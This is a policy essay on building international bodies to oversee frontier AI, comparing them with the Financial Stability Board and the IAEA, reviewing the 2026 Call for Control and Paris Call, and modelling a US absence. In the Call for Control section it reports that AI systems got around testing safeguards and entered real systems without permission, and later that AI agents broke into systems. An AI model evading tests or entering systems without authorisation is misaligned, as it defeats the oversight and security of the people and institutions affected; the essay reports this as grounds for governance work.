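The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, after a financial crisis in which regulators had badly underestimated how much banks in different countries depended on one another. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Its charter creates no legal obligations. Its few dozen staff work in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements, which pays most of the FSB's costs.

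The FSB's rules on failing banks are a good example of its method. In 2015 its members agreed that the world's most important banks should have enough shares and long-term debt to absorb their own losses without help from taxpayers. Since 2022 the minimum has been 18% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. A bank with €500 billion of such assets needs €90 billion in shares and long-term debt.

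The FSB could not order any bank to comply. National regulators wrote the standard into their own rules, and officials from other member countries then reviewed the regulators' work and published the findings. A government that falls behind risks criticism from its peers and doubts among investors, but faces no formal penalty.

Some of these features would suit a body that expects a leading state to leave and rejoin. There is no treaty to ratify, and national regulators carry out most of the work, so the other members can largely still act at home when one is absent.

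But the FSB decides by consensus. If the technology stability board copied that rule, the United States could do it more harm as a reluctant member, able to block decisions, than as an outsider. And because each country adopts the agreed rules itself, a large country can delay adoption elsewhere without voting against anything. The EU twice postponed rules on banks' trading risks that regulators had agreed in a related Basel committee, partly because the United States had not adopted its own version.

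### Why AI is harder to supervise than banking

FSB members supervise the banks they discuss. When they agree on a standard, the Swiss regulator can impose it on UBS and the British one on Barclays. Most governments on a technology board, by contrast, would have no frontier developer to supervise. Schwab and colleagues say that middle powers have to govern models built by companies they can neither license nor tax. They also found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its own findings.

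Even the American government relies on agreements with developers to test their models. A board of AI supervisors would therefore have few members with real supervisory power, whether or not the United States joined.

The comparison still has some value, because regulators outside a bank's home country also have power over it. A foreign bank usually needs a licence to open a branch, and regulators from the countries where a large bank operates share information about it in groups called supervisory colleges. Governments could set up a similar group for each frontier developer. The European Commission could take part and already has legal powers over models on sale in the EU. Australia may gain some powers if parliament passes the law planned for 2027. Britain and Japan would contribute testing skill, but they currently have no power to make a developer do anything.

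Speed is another problem. The full 18% requirement took effect seven years after the agreement on bank losses, while developers replace their leading models within months. A technology board would therefore need standards that apply to any model above a certain level of ability, and its members would have to pass flexible laws before they knew which models those laws would cover.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

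Leaders issued the Call for Control at the UN General Assembly in September. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) dates it to 21 September, while Karadeglija dates it to 22 September. The signatories warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they also wanted mandatory safety testing and shared incident reports.

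The three functions differ greatly in how much they need from a host state. Any group of experts can write a standard. Verification means checking that a developer or government has done what it claims, so inspectors need access. Convening states when a model crosses a threshold falls between the two. If the threshold were the ability to break into a defended network without human help, for example, governments could meet as soon as a test showed that a model had this ability. But they would need an agreed test and someone willing to report the result, usually the developer if the model is unreleased.

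The signatories include Canada, Finland, Norway, Germany, Ireland, South Africa, Turkey and Australia. Reports put the total at 20 or slightly more, and early ones differed on whether France signed. In November France issued a declaration that named the Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation, which suggests support but doesn't establish that France signed. Neither the United States nor China signed. The word "explore" is also cautious, and a government could meet that commitment by attending a few meetings.

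### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted an online and in-person meeting on 9 November 2026 that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people took part, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States, which all took part, and China |
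| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Google and Meta |

Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) relays the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office and also names four research and civil-society groups. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* counts Japan among the endorsers, but Japan is not on that list. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. New signatories can still join.

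In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the evaluations would draw on the work of the Network and focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

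The other two commitments cover warnings and responsibility. Signatories promised to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated international mechanism for both. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and build in ways to shut them down.

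The Paris Call is unusual mainly because governments and companies signed the same text. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That description is generous, since 16 companies, including Google and Meta, had signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

Critics, including the French AI safety group CeSIA, object that nobody can enforce it. Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. According to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*, no international authority could order a company to suspend a model, and companies and researchers still disagree about how much access evaluators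 need. Companies say that too much openness would expose weaknesses and sensitive data.

The critics are right about enforcement, but the public repository could put some pressure on companies even without it. If OpenAI published comparable results for each new model and Microsoft published none, customers and journalists would notice. A deadline would have made this more likely, as the Seoul deadline seems to have done, but the French announcement of the Paris Call gave no timetable.

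### An atomic energy agency for AI

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar International AI Agency, which would promote research, share the benefits of AI, develop safeguards, and monitor whether countries followed them.

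Belfield expects the agency to grow out of existing forums. The national institutes would first run evaluations of frontier models, then expand their work through the Network. Governments would agree on safeguards at the AI summits and begin monitoring compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would come last.

Each country would first need its own rules. A developer planning a training run above a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ operations, would have to notify its government and assess the risks. Auditors could look for undeclared runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for undeclared training. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

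Chips would also give countries a reason to join, because under a companion agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only those that complied with the safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because so few companies make them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each of the sensitive nuclear goods that supplier countries control.

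This reasoning depends on frontier models continuing to need huge, visible data centres. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers could spread training over many small sites or get the same results with far less computing.

A larger weakness of the nuclear comparison is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. An AI agency would need to inspect the strongest countries fully, because most of the data centres worth inspecting are in the United States and China. The exemption that made the nuclear system acceptable to the strongest countries would leave an AI agency with little to inspect.

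American policy has also moved away from Belfield's starting point. In 2024 a US executive order required companies to report large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Six design choices and their costs

A new body could prevent any single state from vetoing its decisions by requiring only a two-thirds majority, or eight governments out of twelve. This would protect it against the kind of obstruction that left the WTO's court of appeal without judges. However, a leading state has less reason to join a body that can outvote it. Since no vote could make that state hand over an unreleased model, majority voting is most useful for appointments, budgets and technical standards.

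Governments can prepare for a leading state's return by suspending the parts of an agreement that make little sense without it, as the Pacific governments did with 22 provisions after the United States left. An AI agreement might suspend a chapter on exchanging results from unreleased models until a host state joined. If the chapter revived automatically, the returning state would regain everything it had negotiated without giving anything new, but the Pacific rule of unanimous consent could keep that state waiting.

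Open accession would let any country join once it met published conditions. No single member could block an applicant, as any member can under the Pacific agreement. An open body can make up for a departure by recruiting, but a country might also join to slow the work down or learn about other members' weaknesses. The conditions should therefore cover security, and a government could receive incident warnings before any sensitive test results.

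Independent funding matters because a departing state can take a large share of the budget with it, as the United States did when it left the UN's industrial development body. If a member that pays 25% of the budget leaves, the others have to pay a third more to maintain it. If each member's share were capped at 10%, they would have to pay at most about 11% more. But a cap makes membership more expensive for smaller countries from the start, and a powerful state that pays little may take little interest. Foundations could help with funding, as the Rockefeller Foundation did for the League of Nations' economists. Fees from developers would be riskier, because a company unhappy with a test result could threaten to stop paying.

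A narrow technical task can keep a reluctant state's experts involved, as when American officials helped draft the League's model tax treaties. It also gives politicians less to attack. But it may also lead members to avoid the question the public most wants answered, as the Network's institutes have done by not settling which results are dangerous.

The evidence is most mixed on whether companies should be members. The American letter carriers' union opposed leaving the Universal Postal Union because letter carriers would have lost work, so a group with a stake in a forum can defend it at home. But American manufacturers helped defeat the International Trade Organization after its rules disappointed them. Companies with a vote could weaken the standards meant to restrain them, and those that joined might drop out if Google and Meta avoided the same costs. The Financial Stability Board consults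 banks but does not admit them as members. An AI body could likewise consult developers and ask them to sign specific promises on access and incident reports, without letting them vote on the rules.

Several sources of model access would make a body harder to cut off, just as India's trade deal with the EU helped it in talks with Washington. But the number of companies is a poor measure of this protection. Suppose three developers each have a 20% chance of withdrawing access in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.8%. If all three are American and the main danger is a request from the White House, that chance could be close to 20%. To reduce this shared risk, a body would also need European or Chinese models, and would need to draw on the European Commission's legal right to evaluate models sold in the EU. However, the European models are less capable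 than the leading American ones, and close work with Chinese developers could make American companies more reluctant to share.

These choices can conflict. A strong majority rule makes the body easier to run without the United States but less attractive to it, while a very narrow task has the opposite effect. Governments could pursue the two aims separately by opening a small technical group to every willing state and letting the states prepared to act make decisions about their own markets.

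### Three years without the United States

Suppose the United States stays out of all four bodies from January 2027 to December 2029. It sends no money or officials, and it asks American developers not to give new models to foreign testers before release. It does not punish countries that join, and it lets companies discuss models that are already on sale. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the absence would outlast it by almost a year.

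A technology stability board would probably survive if its members kept it as small as the Financial Stability Board (FSB). In the first year, they could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and how soon to warn one another. The board's influence by 2029 would depend mostly on national parliaments. If Australia, Canada, Britain and Japan all required developers to report incidents and let regulators test models on sale, the size of their combined market might lead companies to follow one set of rules. Without such laws, officials would be reviewing one another's voluntary guidance. The United States could easily rejoin because there would be no treaty to renegotiate, but under a consensus rule it could then block changes to what the others had built.

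The UN institution would be the easiest to create but would have the most trouble doing its full job. A majority of the General Assembly could set up a small office over American objections, just as it appointed the scientific panel's members. The office could write standards and call meetings, but verification would almost certainly need a treaty or the host state's consent. The slow progress of the Council of Europe's AI convention suggests that a treaty might take more than three years. The institution would also be financially vulnerable if it relied on the UN's regular budget, of which the United States is supposed to pay 22%. A separate fund would protect it better. China might join without the United States, which would bring in one host state but make it easier for American officials to dismiss the institution as a tool of their rival.

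American companies already support the Paris Call, so the evaluation framework could begin with models on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish results, and evaluators could test Google's released models as ordinary customers. The framework would still lack early warnings about unreleased models. The Call's signatories also plan to use the work of the Network. The United States is still a member, so American officials could object to that work within the Network.

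French politics may be a more immediate danger. Macron cannot stand in the presidential election of April 2027, and his successor may not care about the project. Unless the signatories have given the repository a permanent home and budget by then, it could fade away even if the United States doesn't oppose it.

Group size also matters. In the earlier invented example, each of *n* smaller states gained *an* − 3, where *a* was the share of access that remained. The six governments behind the Paris Call would need to keep more than half of the original access to gain anything, while a group of 20, as in the Call for Control, would need to keep more than 15%. Real governments do not contribute equally, and some of the 20 may have no testing staff, so the larger group's actual advantage would be smaller.

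A US departure would weaken Belfield's agency the most. The agency could not inspect data centres in the United States. The threat to withhold chips would not be credible either, because American companies design the chips and the US government controls much of the export licensing. Members could still try out audits in their own data centres. American companies own some of these and might agree to audits that revealed nothing about their customers. By the end of 2029 the agency could have a tested method and trained inspectors, which a US government could use if it wanted to check what China was doing.

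The one nuclear precedent for an American absence came in September 1982, when the United States suspended its participation in the IAEA after members rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. It returned the next year. The IAEA survived, but an absence of a few months is much easier to withstand than one of three years, and the agency already had inspectors and legal agreements.

All four bodies could still exist at the end of this scenario, but none would give governments reliable warning of what the next American model could do. The technology board and the Paris framework would have the best chance of changing how developers treat released models.

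The result would be worse if the United States also pressed others to leave. The draft letter on Pax Silica, which warned partners against joining "duplicative initiatives", suggests how it might do that. A government that depends on American chips might then stay away from all four, whatever their voting rules.

### Whether middle powers can lead

Supporters of the new bodies think middle powers have more influence than one would expect of countries without frontier developers. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. She told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute after it tested Claude Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She also insisted that this cooperation should not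 be seen as weakening Britain's ties with the United States.

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that because no country can make everything AI needs, small groups of countries with complementary strengths can bargain together. Liu warns against using these supply-chain strengths as weapons. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, the South Korean government built up domestic suppliers, which reduced Japan's influence.

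One of Liu's examples, a supply chain for light-based chip components that links French, Israeli and Swedish firms with an American one, also shows the limits of this approach. Mutual dependence may discourage the United States from cutting off the other countries, but it also means they cannot easily do without the United States.

Chatham House sets out four options for middle powers. They can specialise in something others need, align with one of the two leading powers, share resources with similar countries, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. The new bodies are mainly a way of sharing resources, which works best when countries face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline within the group. The main benefit is defensive, since a country in a group is harder to isolate. The United Arab Emirates has chosen alignment and gained access to advanced American technology.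 Alignment brings faster results but leaves a country exposed if its partner's priorities change, as Britain discovered when it lost early access to an American model.

Sceptics doubt that any of this can restrain frontier developers. According to Schwab and colleagues, the analyst Anton Leicht thinks that international agreements cannot bind a US government determined to control AI development at home, and that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI in their own countries. Other researchers at Chatham House argue that broad coordination will have to wait for a cross-border crisis because private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding promises, and institutions lack enforcement powers.

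The FSB's history supports much of the Chatham House view, including the condition that governments need an existing institution to build on. Governments created the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. The Forum was modest and did not prevent the much larger crisis of 2008, but its existence meant the G20 could expand it within months of that crisis. If the same holds for AI, a weak board set up in 2027 could be worth having even if it changes little before a serious incident.

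The events of 2026 give less support to the idea that a crisis will be enough. AI agents broke into systems in several countries, and within months governments had issued two declarations but created no new institution. Perhaps the harm was too small to prompt one, but a larger incident could also push governments towards secrecy and national control, as the jailbreak that led to the June export order did.

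In a more practical answer to Leicht, Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close gaps in their own laws before they agree on which AI abilities to prohibit internationally. They also describe a view among practitioners that voluntary promises can gradually become common tests and market expectations, which companies then treat much like regulation. No other state can veto domestic laws, but only five of the twenty countries in their sample had more than one provision in each of the four areas studied, which range from risk assessment to incident reporting.

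Britain and Canada took a smaller step on 13 October 2026 by renewing an AI security partnership first announced in 2024. According to the Cabinet Office, they will exchange information about frontier models and testing methods, work on compatible security standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The partnership gives neither country a new way to obtain unreleased models. Some sensitive reports will also go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it makes part of this middle-power arrangement depend on channels shared with the United States.

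Britain will have a larger forum when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise and wants to advance international standards, Libnanews reports. Britain also held the chair in 2009, when G20 leaders meeting in London created the FSB with American support. It cannot count on that support now, and the G20 works by consensus. Burnham could still use the presidency to gather governments willing to start a technology board outside the formal G20 agenda, which the United States could join later.
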